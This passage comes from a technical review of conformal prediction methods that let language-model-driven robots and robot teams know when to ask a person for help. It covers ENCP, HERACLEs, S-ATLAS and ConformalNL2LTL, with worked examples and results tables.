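In CPNav, Chen and colleagues calibrate on the successful path whose weakest step has the highest score. Suppose the confidences after the first block were swapped, with 0.2 after blue and 0.7 after yellow. Ren and colleagues' path would start with blue and have a weakest step of 0.2, whereas the best path would start with yellow and have a weakest step of 0.4. Calibrating on the best path gives a higher threshold. However, the robot can't tell at the first step which path is best, so the method suits a robot that can go back and try another path, but not one whose actions can't be undone, such as pouring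 milk.

### Routes of different lengths

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies sequence calibration to robots that follow written directions through a building. At each viewpoint, the navigation model chooses a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. Routes differ in length and viewpoints differ in their number of options, but the rank argument still holds because it needs only one number per route. *CoFineLLM* had already calibrated on missions of different lengths.

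ENCP adds an adjustment for the model's confidence at each step. It divides the ordinary nonconformity score by 2 − p, where p is the model's highest confidence in any option at that step, and takes the largest result over the route. Multiplying the calibrated quantile by 2 − p gives the cut-off for a particular step. If the quantile is 0.6 and the model's top option has a confidence of 0.95, another option needs at least 0.37 to enter the set. The other options share only 0.05, so the set has one member. If the top option has a confidence of 0.5, another option needs only 0.10. The set therefore grows when the model is less confident, and the proof stays the same because the adjustment is fixed before calibration.

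Feliren and colleagues randomly split one pool of routes into calibration and test sets 300 times, and average coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they instead calibrated in buildings from the models' training data and tested in new ones, only one of six combinations of model and benchmark reached the target for whole routes.

ENCP met the target for coverage of the average step in the new buildings in every comparison, while calibration on pooled steps met it for only one of the six combinations. For DUET, one of the four navigation models, at α = 0.1, pooled calibration covered the correct action at 85.4 percent of steps with 2.6 options per set, and ENCP covered it at 96.5 percent of steps with 6.7 options per set. The change of buildings probably caused part of the pooled method's shortfall. ENCP could lose some coverage to that change and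 still meet the target, because it aims to cover every step of a route and so covers the average step more often than the target requires.

DUET could also ask for help from a simulated assistant that always gave the right move. The robot asked when the prediction set contained more options than a threshold, which varied across tests.

| The robot asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
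|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

A user can thus raise the success rate by accepting more interruptions, but at the looser settings the robot acts on its top choice while several options remain, which breaks KnowNo's rule. Feliren and colleagues warn that their coverage result does not certify even the strictest setting. They recorded their prediction sets while the model followed its own choices, including its mistakes, whereas an assistant who corrects the robot leads it to viewpoints it would not have reached alone. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on correct histories, so a correct answer keeps the robot on the kind of route used to set the threshold.

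## Missions with temporal order, and teams of robots

On a long job, a language model has to pick the right action at each step and also remember the order of the job's parts. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the model only to choose actions. In their system, HERACLEs, conventional software keeps track of the order, and the robot turns to that software first for help.

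### A formula made of plain-language sub-tasks

In HERACLEs, the user writes the mission as an LTL formula whose atomic propositions are sub-tasks in ordinary English, such as "deliver a bottle of water to location A". A proposition becomes true when the robot completes its sub-task. In conventional LTL, this delivery requires seven operators and four propositions: the robot is near the bottle, has grasped it, is near A, and has put the bottle down. Four deliveries with one rule about their order require 16 propositions and 46 operators in conventional LTL, compared with 4 propositions and 10 operators in HERACLEs.

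In the main example, a robot has to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered an apple or a drink. With ∨ for "or", the formula is

◇pen ∧ (¬pen U (drink ∨ apple)).

Here "pen" stands for "deliver the pen to location D", and "drink" and "apple" stand for deliveries to location E. The first part requires the robot to deliver the pen at some point, and the second forbids this until the robot has delivered a drink or an apple.

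Before the robot starts, software converts the formula into a finite automaton, a graph whose nodes are the stages of the mission. This mission has three stages (nothing delivered, food or drink delivered, pen delivered as well), plus a dead end that the robot reaches if it delivers the pen too soon. At each stage, the symbolic planner picks a sub-task that brings the mission closer to its final stage and lists the sub-tasks that the robot must not complete in the meantime.

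The symbolic planner starts with "deliver a drink to E" and forbids delivering the pen. The language model's prompt contains both instructions as text, along with the object locations and the actions taken so far. The model scores every available action, and the calibrated threshold turns the scores into a prediction set. In the example, the set contains "go to location A" and "go to location D".

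KnowNo's robot would now ask a person for help. HERACLEs instead marks delivering the drink as a sub-task the robot is unsure about and has the symbolic planner look for a different one. The formula also allows an apple, so the new sub-task is "deliver an apple to E". Without asking the person anything, the robot goes to location F, picks up the apple, takes it to E, picks up the pen there and takes it to D.

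This help is available only when the formula leaves a choice of sub-tasks. In a simulation with GPT-3.5, the mission was to bring a drink to the same location twice, and the prediction set for the first trip contained both a bottle of water and a can of Coke. No other sub-task would have advanced the mission, so the robot asked the user. In another simulation, the mission was to deliver either of two Cokes. An obstacle blocked the first can, so the symbolic planner switched to the second without asking the user. The mission fails if obstacles block every way to complete it.

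When a formula requires two deliveries in either order, switching to the other delivery may only postpone the request for help, since the robot still has to make the delivery it was unsure about.

### The completion guarantee and its assumptions

HERACLEs calibrates on whole missions, as KnowNo does for plans of several steps, so each calibration mission contributes the lowest confidence that the language model gave to a correct action. The theorem is that the robot completes a new mission with probability at least 1 − α, under these assumptions:

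- The robot carries out every action without error.
- The symbolic planner is complete, meaning that it finds a workable sequence of sub-tasks whenever one exists.
- The propositions are independent, so completing one sub-task never rules out another.
- The robot can satisfy the formula in finite time.
- Calibration and deployment missions are independent draws from one distribution, and all of them are feasible.
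- The user answers correctly.

The independence assumption is needed because the symbolic planner plans only one sub-task ahead. If a mission required baking a cake and delivering the last egg, the planner might bake the cake first and use up the egg. A planner that works out the whole sequence in advance would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues chose to plan one sub-task at a time because it is faster.

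The finite-time assumption excludes the operator "always". A user cannot write □¬parking_lot_2 ("never enter parking lot 2"), because the robot might still enter later, however long it has stayed out. The user can instead use "until" to forbid the parking lot until the mission is over. But any such ban reaches the language model only as a sentence in its prompt. The symbolic planner works out that the pen must wait, and the language model then has to choose actions that respect this. Delivering the pen early counts as one of the failures that α allows.

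### Accuracy as missions grow

The researchers first switched off all requests for help and compared HERACLEs with three other language-model planners. SayCan picks the action with the highest language-model score, weighted by the chance that the robot can carry it out (here always 1). CMAS has one language model write the next action for every robot in a team, here a team of one. ProgPrompt presents the task to the model as a computer program. The researchers translated each formula into English by hand for these three planners.

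The 111 missions involved moving cans, bottles, an apple and a pen, some of which were inside closed containers. Easy missions had one sub-task, medium ones had two, and hard ones had four to six, often with rules about the order of the sub-tasks.

| Language model | Planner | Easy (25 missions) | Medium (15) | Hard (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HERACLEs | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| | SayCan | 96% | 40% | 14% |
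| | CMAS | 56% | 20% | 0% |
| | ProgPrompt | 48% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3-8b | HERACLEs | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| | SayCan | 88% | 36% | 18% |
| | CMAS | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| | ProgPrompt | 44% | 18% | 0% |

*Share of missions planned correctly, without any help.*

The comparison with SayCan is the most informative because HERACLEs and SayCan used the same prompt format and, with help switched off, the same rule for picking an action. Their scores are identical on easy missions, which can't be broken down further, so the gap on harder missions comes from splitting the mission into sub-tasks. HERACLEs can split a mission because the user states its structure in the formula, whereas the other planners had to work it out from a sentence.

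The gap is probably smaller with newer models. In later experiments with GPT-4o, Sundarsingh and colleagues found that CMAS planned 88 percent of 182 single-robot missions correctly, though those plans listed broader actions than the ones here.

HERACLEs is slower than CMAS because the language model has to score all 17 actions separately at every step. With GPT-3.5, HERACLEs took 14 seconds on average to produce a plan, compared with 3 seconds for CMAS. The symbolic planner accounted for only about 27 microseconds per sub-task.

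### Fewer questions than KnowNo

In the tests that allowed requests for help, HERACLEs and KnowNo received the same missions and calibration data, but KnowNo received each mission as a single English instruction.

| Language model | Target | HERACLEs: missions completed | HERACLEs: help rate | KnowNo: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
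| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

Wang and colleagues do not say whether these help rates are per step or per mission, but they use the same measure for both systems, and the difference is large.

Without help, HERACLEs planned 89.7 percent of missions correctly with Llama 3-8b and 81.3 percent with Llama 2-13b, yet at a 90 percent target it asked for help more than twice as often with Llama 3-8b, the more accurate model. The help rate depends both on how often a model's top choice is right and on how far correct actions score above wrong ones, especially at each mission's worst step.

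In another experiment, the researchers directly tested whether breaking up the mission reduces the number of questions. They wrote a mission to deliver four objects in any order in four equivalent ways, with progressively more of the work in a single proposition.

| Propositions in the formula | Deliveries in the largest proposition | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
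| 1 | 4 | 85% |

*Llama 2-13b with a 90 percent target, averaged over ten calibration sets.*

The last version's formula is the shortest and easiest to write, but it leaves the symbolic planner nothing to break down. HERACLEs then works like KnowNo and asks for help about as often, which is more than it does with any of the longer formulas.

The completion rates met their targets, but they measure only the average over many calibration sets. The researchers drew 20 new calibration missions for every test mission and repeated the procedure 100 times. An engineer who drew 20 missions once and kept the threshold would have a 39 percent chance of long-run coverage below the 90 percent target.

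With GPT-3.5, the help rate was only 2.56 percent at a coverage target of 95 percent, and 2.70 percent at a target of 97 percent. However, guaranteeing 97 percent coverage requires at least 33 calibration missions. The researchers used 20 with the Llama models, so the 97 percent guarantee holds for GPT-3.5 only if they used at least 33 there.

### Robots that choose in turn

Conformal planners for a single robot can in principle control a team, if the team counts as one robot that performs several actions at once. But conformal prediction then requires a score for every joint action, and a team of N robots that can each choose among |S| actions has |S|^N joint actions. With 28 actions each, two robots have 784 joint actions, three have 21,952 and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹.

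*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this by having the robots choose in turn. The user gives its system, S-ATLAS, a mission in plain English, such as taking the bread, the apple and the tomato to the table and the potato to the sink, without assigning any part of it to a particular robot. At each time step, the first robot's language model scores that robot's 28 possible actions. Each robot's choice is added to the next robot's prompt, which therefore contains everything the team has done so far and what the earlier robots are about to do. For N robots with |S| possible actions each, a time step takes N × |S| scores, which is 84 for three robots and 420 for fifteen.

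Each robot has its own prediction set, so the user can tell which robot needs help. A set of joint actions would not show this as clearly, and the user would have to choose among combinations of moves.

The robots execute the plan synchronously and only once it is complete, so the user answers any questions before the robots move. The method assumes that the locations of all objects are known and do not change in the meantime.

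### One guarantee for the whole team

The robots' decisions depend on one another, so S-ATLAS treats the whole mission as a single calibration example. If the mission lasts H time steps, it contains H × N decisions, which form one long sequence. The mission's nonconformity score is

1 − (lowest confidence given to the correct action, over all robots and all time steps).

Suppose two robots plan two time steps, and the correct actions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 at the first step and 0.8 and 0.4 at the second. The score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, from the second robot's last decision. Every robot uses the same threshold, and each can build its set when its turn comes, as in a single robot's plan.

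With probability at least 1 − α, every robot's set contains the correct action at every step. If the robots carry out the plan without error and the person answers correctly, the team completes the mission with at least that probability. Engineers do not have to divide α among the robots.

However, a bigger team makes more decisions, so there are more chances for one low confidence to lower the threshold. In the last section's invented example, the threshold fell from 0.19 for three decisions to 0.10 for ten. It would fall to 0.04 for fifteen robots over four time steps, which is 60 decisions. That threshold would exclude little, because it is barely above the 0.036 each action would get if the language model spread its confidence evenly over 28 actions.

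When the robots in a team are interchangeable, any of them could fetch the apple, so nearly every mission has several correct plans. The guarantee then holds only if the person, when asked for help, picks the acceptable action with the highest confidence score, so S-ATLAS has to show her the scores.

### Changing the order before asking a person

When a robot's set contains several actions, S-ATLAS can try a different order of robots before asking the user. The robot draws a new order, and the whole team chooses again for that time step. This repeats until every set contains one action or the team has used up its W extra attempts, where the user chooses W. If a robot's set still contains several actions after those attempts, the robot asks the user for help.

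In one mission, three robots had to move several items, including a bottle of water from a closed fridge. The first robot's set contained "go to the location of the water bottle" and "go to the location of the fridge". After the robots were reordered, a different robot went first and its set contained only the fridge option, so the team could proceed. Since the bottle was in the fridge, the two original options may have meant much the same thing. Wang, He and Kantaros tried one reordering in each of five missions where GPT-3.5 had produced a set with several options, and in two of them the new sets had a single option. They point out that reordering changes little in the prompt, which suggests that part of the original uncertainty came from incidental wording.

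They also argue that reordering preserves the guarantee, because the calibration missions can themselves use orders drawn at random at each time step. This covers a random order, but not an order that the robots keep because it happened to produce singletons. For example, suppose that α is 0.1, a mission has one time step, and a random order has the following outcomes:

- In 50 percent of cases, every robot's set contains only the correct action.
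- In 10 percent, some robot's set contains only a wrong action.
- In 40 percent, some set has several actions, and every set includes the correct one.

A team that asks a person whenever a set has several actions fails 10 percent of the time, which is the guaranteed rate. A team that first tries one new order also fails when the first order gives several actions and the second gives a wrong singleton. If the two orders are independent, this adds 0.4 × 0.1 and raises the failure rate to 14 percent. With unlimited attempts, the rate rises to 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. The rate rises because the team retries when a set would have led to a useful question, but not when the set is a wrong singleton.

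In practice, the orders are not independent, because their prompts are so similar, and the effect may be much smaller. For one time step and one extra attempt, the failure rate cannot exceed 2α, since each order misses a correct action with probability at most α. A stricter calibration would use the lowest confidence across all orders the robots might try, but this requires more queries to the language model and lowers the threshold.

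HERACLEs has the same problem when it switches sub-tasks, because it replaces a sub-task whose set has several options with one whose only option may be wrong. Even so, its completion rates stayed above target in the experiments. The main S-ATLAS experiments set W to 0, so they do not test reordering.

### Results for teams of up to fifteen

Wang, He and Kantaros tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions for one, three, ten or fifteen robots. Each mission had up to ten sub-tasks and at most one safety rule, such as "Robot 1 should never pick up a knife". With GPT-3.5 and 30 calibration missions for each test mission, the robots completed 94.6 percent of missions at a target of 90 percent, and 96.6 percent at a target of 95 percent.

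| Language model | Help rate at 90% target | Help rate at 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3-8b | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2-7b | 25% | 40% |

These rates are per decision, and a team makes many decisions in a mission. Three robots with nine time steps make 27, so a help rate of 4.4 percent means about 1.2 questions per mission if the questions are evenly spread. At a target of 95 percent, the figure is about 2.2.

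The completion rates are averages over missions with all team sizes, and only 8 of the 110 missions involved fifteen robots. A planner could fail all eight and still meet a target of 90 percent. A user who cares about large teams would need to calibrate on large-team missions.

The results by team size come from a comparison in which no planner received help and S-ATLAS always took the action with the highest score. The other planners were CMAS, now planning for whole teams, and DMAS, in which each robot has its own language model and the models exchange messages about what to do.

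| Robots | Missions | Maximum time steps | S-ATLAS | CMAS | DMAS | Planning time, S-ATLAS | Planning time, CMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 15 | 93% | 37% | 37% | 0.15 min | 0.03 min |
| 3 | 55 | 9 | 83% | 30% | 28% | 0.32 min | 0.06 min |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 95% | 60% | 5% | 0.83 min | 0.17 min |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 88% | 25% | 0% | 1.2 min | 0.3 min |

*Share of missions planned correctly with GPT-3.5, without help.*

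Accuracy did not fall steadily as teams grew, because ten robots can finish in four time steps the same work that takes three robots about seven. The advantage over CMAS and DMAS probably comes partly from the multiple-choice format, because those two had to write out their actions and could generate invalid ones.

Of the two smaller models, Llama 3-8b correctly planned 70 percent of the single-robot missions, 56 percent of the three-robot missions, 60 percent of the ten-robot missions and none of the fifteen-robot missions. Llama 2-7b correctly planned 52 percent of the single-robot missions, 20 percent of the three-robot missions and none of the missions for ten or fifteen robots. The team guarantee also applies to models this inaccurate, but the person answering their questions would do much of the planning.

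### Comparison with centralized planning

The comparison between S-ATLAS and a planner that scores every joint action had to be limited to two robots and 20 missions.

| | S-ATLAS, Llama 2-7b | Centralized, Llama 2-7b | S-ATLAS, Llama 3-8b | Centralized, Llama 3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 3 min | 23 min | 4 min | 24 min |
| Help rate, 80% target | 16% | 62% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Help rate, 90% target | 29% | 88% | 8% | 30% |

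The help rates are not quite comparable, because S-ATLAS makes two decisions per time step and the centralized planner makes one. If S-ATLAS asks for help on 29 percent of its decisions, then between 29 and 58 percent of time steps involve a question. That is still well below the centralized planner's 88 percent, and S-ATLAS also has the lower rate in the other three comparisons after the same adjustment.

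To reduce computation, a centralized planner can have the language model propose a few joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot, and score only those. When GPT-3.5 proposed four, the list contained a valid joint action at 95 percent of steps for one robot, 85 percent for two, 48 percent for three and 20 percent for ten. Proposing up to ten joint actions for three robots hardly helped, and the list still contained a valid one at only 48 to 52 percent of steps. If steps were independent, fewer than one in a hundred seven-step plans for three robots would have a valid joint action on every list.

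### When one robot may miss

S-ATLAS counts a mission as covered only if every robot's set is right at every step. Some missions don't need every robot to be accurate. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of five robots tracking a moving target, where only four need to keep their errors within bounds. Their method covers errors in control and estimation, not language. It scores a mission by the largest error that remains after excluding as many of the worst robots as the user permits. If the robots' largest tracking errors were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4 metres, the mission would score 1.4 when all five must stay within bounds and 0.5 when one may exceed them. The robots' errors can depend on one another, because each mission still contributes only one score, or one for each class of robot if the team mixes,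 say, ground and aerial robots.

The same idea would raise the threshold for a team that takes orders in language, so the team would ask fewer questions. But it doesn't carry over directly, because in S-ATLAS a robot's wrong action becomes part of the prompt for every robot after it. Those robots then face situations that calibration on correct histories did not cover. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the communication between language-model agents.

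### Translated formulas for teams

HERACLEs controls one robot and needs the user to write a formula. S-ATLAS controls a team from plain English, but it never produces a formula, so the language model has to keep track of the order of events. Neither system guarantees a correct translation of a team's instructions into a formula.

Sundarsingh and colleagues come closest with ConformalNL2LTL, which translates instructions into LTL at a success rate the user chooses. In their demonstrations, they pair it with a symbolic planner designed for multiple robots but use only one robot. They leave formal integration with multi-robot LTL planners to future work. *SCP-NL2TL*, which bounds how often a wrong formula gets through, could also supply a formula to such a planner.

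Other work translates natural language into temporal logic for robot teams. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) translates requirements into LTL for several simultaneous missions and converts each formula into an automaton. *PIP-LLM* (2025), which coordinates robot teams from natural language, cites the method Nl2Hltl2Plan, which uses a hierarchical form of temporal logic. Neither translation method appears to bound how often the formula is wrong, and as of late 2026 no published system seems to combine conformal translation with multi-robot LTL planning.

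In theory, if the symbolic planner is correct and complete and its formula refers to actions the robots can carry out directly, the team succeeds whenever the translation is right, so the translator's guarantee also holds for the team. If the formula instead contains plain-language sub-tasks, as in HERACLEs, a language model still has to choose the actions, and its allowed failure rate adds to the translator's. If each is allowed to fail 5 percent of the time, the team would complete at least 90 percent of missions.

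The calibration data would be hard to produce in practice, because someone would have to write correct formulas for many team missions and decide what an instruction such as "two of you check the warehouse" requires of each robot.

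## Translating an instruction into a formula with a guaranteed success rate

HERACLEs needs a user who can write an LTL formula. ConformalNL2LTL, the translator by Sundarsingh and colleagues, writes the formula from plain English. The user chooses a failure allowance α, and the formula is guaranteed to match the instruction with probability at least 1 − α over scenarios. A formula matches if the plans that satisfy it are exactly the plans that carry out the instruction.

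A scenario here is an instruction and a list of the robot's skills, such as moving, picking up and putting down objects, and taking pictures. The translator receives no map or list of propositions, so it has to derive a proposition such as p_red_box from the words "the red box". The same translator can therefore be used in many buildings, but it will also translate an instruction about a box that does not exist.

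### One operator or proposition at a time

Nobody can list every possible formula as an option, so Sundarsingh and colleagues split the translation into a series of short questions. At each step, the language model receives the translation rules, some worked examples, the instruction and the formula so far. It outputs the next operator or atomic proposition, which software adds to the formula before prompting the model again. The process ends when the model outputs "/".

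The formula for "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" is ◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)). It has four operators and three propositions, so the translation takes at least eight decisions, including the end marker.

The scores come from repeated sampling, so the method also works with models that hide their token probabilities. Each step goes as follows.

1. The software puts the same question to the model m times (ten times in most of the experiments).
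2. It discards replies that are neither a permitted operator nor a proposition in the required format. The format for picking up box 1 is "p_box_1", so "pick_box_1" is out.
3. It merges propositions with similar wording. To do this, it converts each wording into a vector and measures the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the similarity reaches 0.75, the more frequent wording replaces the rarer one. Propositions with different numbers never merge, so "box_1" and "package_2" stay separate.
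4. It scores each remaining option by its share of the valid replies.

A bad merger can remove the correct proposition. The guarantee still holds because the same errors occur during calibration and raise the nonconformity scores, but this requires engineers to keep m and the similarity cut-off the same in calibration and deployment.

The red-box instruction is a small example with m = 5. At one step, one of the five replies is invalid. The other four merge into two options with frequencies of 3/4 and 1/4, and the threshold determines what happens next.

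| Threshold | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or lower | both options | the translator seeks help |
| above 0.25, up to 0.75 | the more frequent option | the option goes into the formula |
| above 0.75 | empty | the translation fails |

Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same result here because four replies allow few different scores. If the rarer option is correct, the translator puts the wrong piece into the formula without asking a question at either threshold. If the prediction set is empty, the translation stops, whereas KnowNo's robot would ask a person for help.

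### A second model before a person

When the prediction set contains several options, ConformalNL2LTL queries a second language model before asking a person for help. In the experiments, the first model was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the second was DeepSeek-V3. The second model answers the same question m times, and the software builds a second prediction set from those answers, using the same threshold. If exactly one option is in both sets, it goes into the formula. If several are, a person chooses among them. If none are, the translation ends and counts as a failure.

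Suppose the threshold is 0.2, so the first model's set contains both red-box options. Call the more frequent one A and the other B. The outcome then depends on the second model's replies, which are invented for this example.

| Second model's frequencies | Second model's set | In both sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A goes into the formula |
| A 0.6, B 0.4 | A and B | A and B | a person chooses |
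| C 1.0 | C | nothing | the translation fails |

In the last row, A may well have been correct, and a person who saw the first model's set could have picked it. The second model reduces the number of questions but also loses some correct translations that a person would have picked. A wrong option can also be the only one left if both models make the same mistake. The published algorithm halts when the remaining options do not include the correct one, but a person has to notice this, and nobody checks when only one option remains.

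The software queries the second model only when the first model's set has several options, so if the set has only one option and it is wrong, it enters the formula unchecked. *SCP-NL2TL* describes the second model as stronger, but the method does not require it to be.

### Why both models share one score

The intersection of two prediction sets can be less reliable than either set, because it contains the correct option only if both sets do. By the union bound, the intersection of K sets that each have coverage 1 − α is guaranteed coverage of only 1 − Kα (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024). If two models are calibrated separately for 95 percent coverage, the intersection of their sets is therefore guaranteed only 90 percent.

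Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this loss by calibrating the two models together. Write s₁, …, s_H for the correct pieces of a formula, and F₁ and F₂ for the frequencies that the first and second models give them. The nonconformity score of the scenario is

1 − (lowest value of F₁(sₜ) or F₂(sₜ) at any step t).

Suppose the correct pieces of a three-step formula have frequencies of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 in the first model and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 in the second. The score is the lowest of the six, 0.5. As with multi-step plans, each calibration scenario gives one score, and the question at each step includes the correct formula up to that point.

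With probability at least 1 − α, all of these frequencies reach the threshold in a new scenario, so both models' sets contain the correct piece at every step. If the first model's set has only one option, that option is correct. If it has several, the software keeps only the options that are in both sets. The correct piece is among them, so the software either accepts it as the only option left or shows it to a person, who is assumed to choose correctly. The finished formula is therefore correct. This guarantee holds however closely the two models' mistakes are related, because the calibration scores already reflect any connection.

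Coverage can exceed the target because calibration counts the second model's frequency at every step, including steps where the software would not query that model in deployment. The joint score is also never lower than the first model's score, so the threshold stays the same or falls, and the first model's sets stay the same or grow. The second model reduces the number of questions only if it removes more options than the lower threshold adds. The proof does not guarantee this reduction, so it has to be shown by experiment.

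Calibration requires many samples. For 200 scenarios with eight decisions each, sampling two models ten times per decision produces 32,000 replies. In deployment, an eight-step formula requires 80 replies from the first model, plus ten from the second at each uncertain step.

If a model never produces the correct piece in a calibration scenario, a person types it in with a frequency of zero, which gives the scenario the highest possible nonconformity score, 1. With 200 scenarios, the threshold depends on the 191st smallest score for a 95 percent target and the 199th smallest for 99 percent. The threshold therefore falls to zero once there are ten such scenarios at 95 percent, or two at 99 percent. The set would then have to include replies that neither model gave. Because the algorithm builds its sets only from sampled replies, the guarantee would no longer apply to them.

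### Different formulas with the same meaning

"Visit the kitchen and the office" has two correct translations, ◇kitchen ∧ ◇office and ◇office ∧ ◇kitchen. To handle such cases, Sundarsingh and colleagues adapt the solution that Ren and colleagues used for plans. When several pieces of a formula are correct at a calibration step, they use the one that the first model produced most often. In deployment, a person asked for help must choose the same way, so the software must show how often that model produced each option.

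This rule is easier to follow for formulas than for plans, because when two formulas mean the same thing, a person can choose either one.

Equivalent formulas can still cause a failure when the two models tend to produce different ones. Suppose that after the first ◇, the first model's set contains "kitchen" and a mistaken "garage", while the second model always writes "office". The sets have nothing in common, so the translation ends, although both models may have been building a correct formula. Calibration accounts for such cases by lowering the threshold, which tends to admit more options at other steps too.

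### Results on 1,000 delivery tasks

Sundarsingh and colleagues wrote 1,000 instructions for a delivery robot and paired each with a formula. The 365 easy tasks need at most two propositions. The 440 medium ones need three or four, as in "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1", and the 195 hard ones need more. The researchers ran ten trials for each target success rate, drawing 200 tasks for calibration and 20 for testing in each trial, and checked the resulting formulas by hand. They then repeated the trials without the second model.

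| Target | Second model | Correct formulas | Decisions made by a person | Formulas needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | yes | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | yes | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | yes | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 95% | no | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | no | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | no | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

All six success rates are close to their targets. With 200 test translations per row, chance alone can move a rate by about three percentage points at the 95 percent target, so the small shortfalls are not evidence against the guarantee. If an engineer calibrates only once, on 200 scenarios with a 95 percent target, there is up to a 45 percent chance that the long-run success rate will be below 95 percent.

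The second model made a much larger difference to the help rate. At the 95 percent target, it reduced the share of formulas that needed a person from 30 percent to none, while the success rate stayed about the same.

This matters more because the questions are hard for the people the translator is meant to serve. The user has to choose the next piece of a logical formula, and someone who could do that reliably might not need a translator. If a user answers one question in five wrongly, at least 7 percent of formulas would contain a wrong answer from her at the 99 percent target without the second model. With the second model, about 1 percent would, assuming that few formulas need more than one question.

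The published success rates count both halted translations and wrong formulas as failures, so they do not show how many wrong formulas would have reached a planner.

Sampling fewer replies per step made the scores coarser and led to more questions. With no second model, a 95 percent target and five replies per step instead of ten, the success rate was 95.15 percent, but the share of formulas that needed a person's help rose from 30 to 58 percent.

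### Other translators on the same tasks

For comparison, the researchers ran several translators that never ask for help on 182 tasks from the same dataset.

| Translator | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| ConformalNL2LTL's first model, always taking the most frequent reply | 87.4% |
| Lang2LTL, with ConformalNL2LTL's worked examples added | 82.87% |
| Lang2LTL, with its own examples | 53.53% |
| nl2spec | 73.16% |

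Lang2LTL first finds the landmarks in an instruction and matches them to propositions, then replaces them with placeholders and translates the sentence. nl2spec translates fragments of the instruction and lets a user correct them before it writes the whole formula. The researchers switched off these corrections so that no translator had human help, which made the test fair but removed nl2spec's main feature.

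The percentages for the first three rows give equal weight to easy, medium and hard tasks. An earlier version of the paper lists the first model's success rates as 97.18, 89.34 and 75.67 percent for the three levels, and their plain average is 87.4 percent. Weighted by how many tasks of each level the dataset contains, the rate would be about 89.5 percent. ConformalNL2LTL reached 94.44 percent with two models and no human help, so calibration and the second model together added roughly five to seven percentage points. (The success rates in the main test may be weighted in a similar way. Simple shares of 200 tests would be multiples of 0.5 percent, and several of the rates are not.)

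Hard tasks make up just under a fifth of the dataset, so a translator could get a quarter of them wrong and still meet a 95 percent target if it got everything else right.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, tested other translators on the same dataset. They marked the propositions in each sentence in advance, so the translators only had to get the logic right. nl2spec, now using GPT-4.1-mini, scored 78.3 percent. T5, a much smaller model trained for translation, scored 94.9 percent. ConformalNL2LTL achieved about the same at its 95 percent target, but on a harder version of the problem. Specialised training may therefore be a good alternative to sampling two general models many times, and engineers could also calibrate a specialised model.

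Success rates depend heavily on the dataset. When *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested Lang2LTL on a set of written requirements, only 2.1 percent of its formulas were correct, because it could not represent the requirements' nested temporal structure. GPT-4o, given five examples, got 14.7 percent right and often used propositions that did not match the context. Calibrating a translator this inaccurate would probably bring the threshold to zero, since the correct piece would be missing from the samples in too many scenarios.

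### Misplaced brackets and backward implications

Most of the models' mistakes in the delivery tasks were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the first model wrote

◇(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □monument_3

instead of

◇(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ □monument_3).

In the correct formula, "always" applies from the moment the robot takes the picture. In the model's version, it applies from the start, so a planner could satisfy the formula only if the robot started at the monument. This mistake would show up before the robot moved, but many misplaced brackets produce a formula that a planner can satisfy.

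Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest prefix notation, which puts each operator before what it applies to and needs no brackets. The correct formula would then start with ◇ and the mistaken one with ∧. The model could still choose the wrong operator, but it would do so at the first step, where a split between the two in its samples could trigger a request for help. The other common mistake was a proposition that made no sense but had the right format, so the filter let it through.

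GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, and newer models translate better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models handle a substantial share of engineering requirements correctly after seeing a few examples. All the models scored perfectly on a requirement that the researchers had rated as hard, but on another they often reversed the if-then operator, so that the consequence became the condition. Such shared errors limit what a second model can correct.

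### Whose reading counts as correct

One of the hard tasks tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". Write D for the delivery, ◇(house_4 ∧ ◇(p_pass_4 ∧ ◇(office_1 ∧ pd))). The instruction has at least two readings:

- (¬region_5 U street_4) ∧ D
- ¬region_5 U (street_4 ∧ D)

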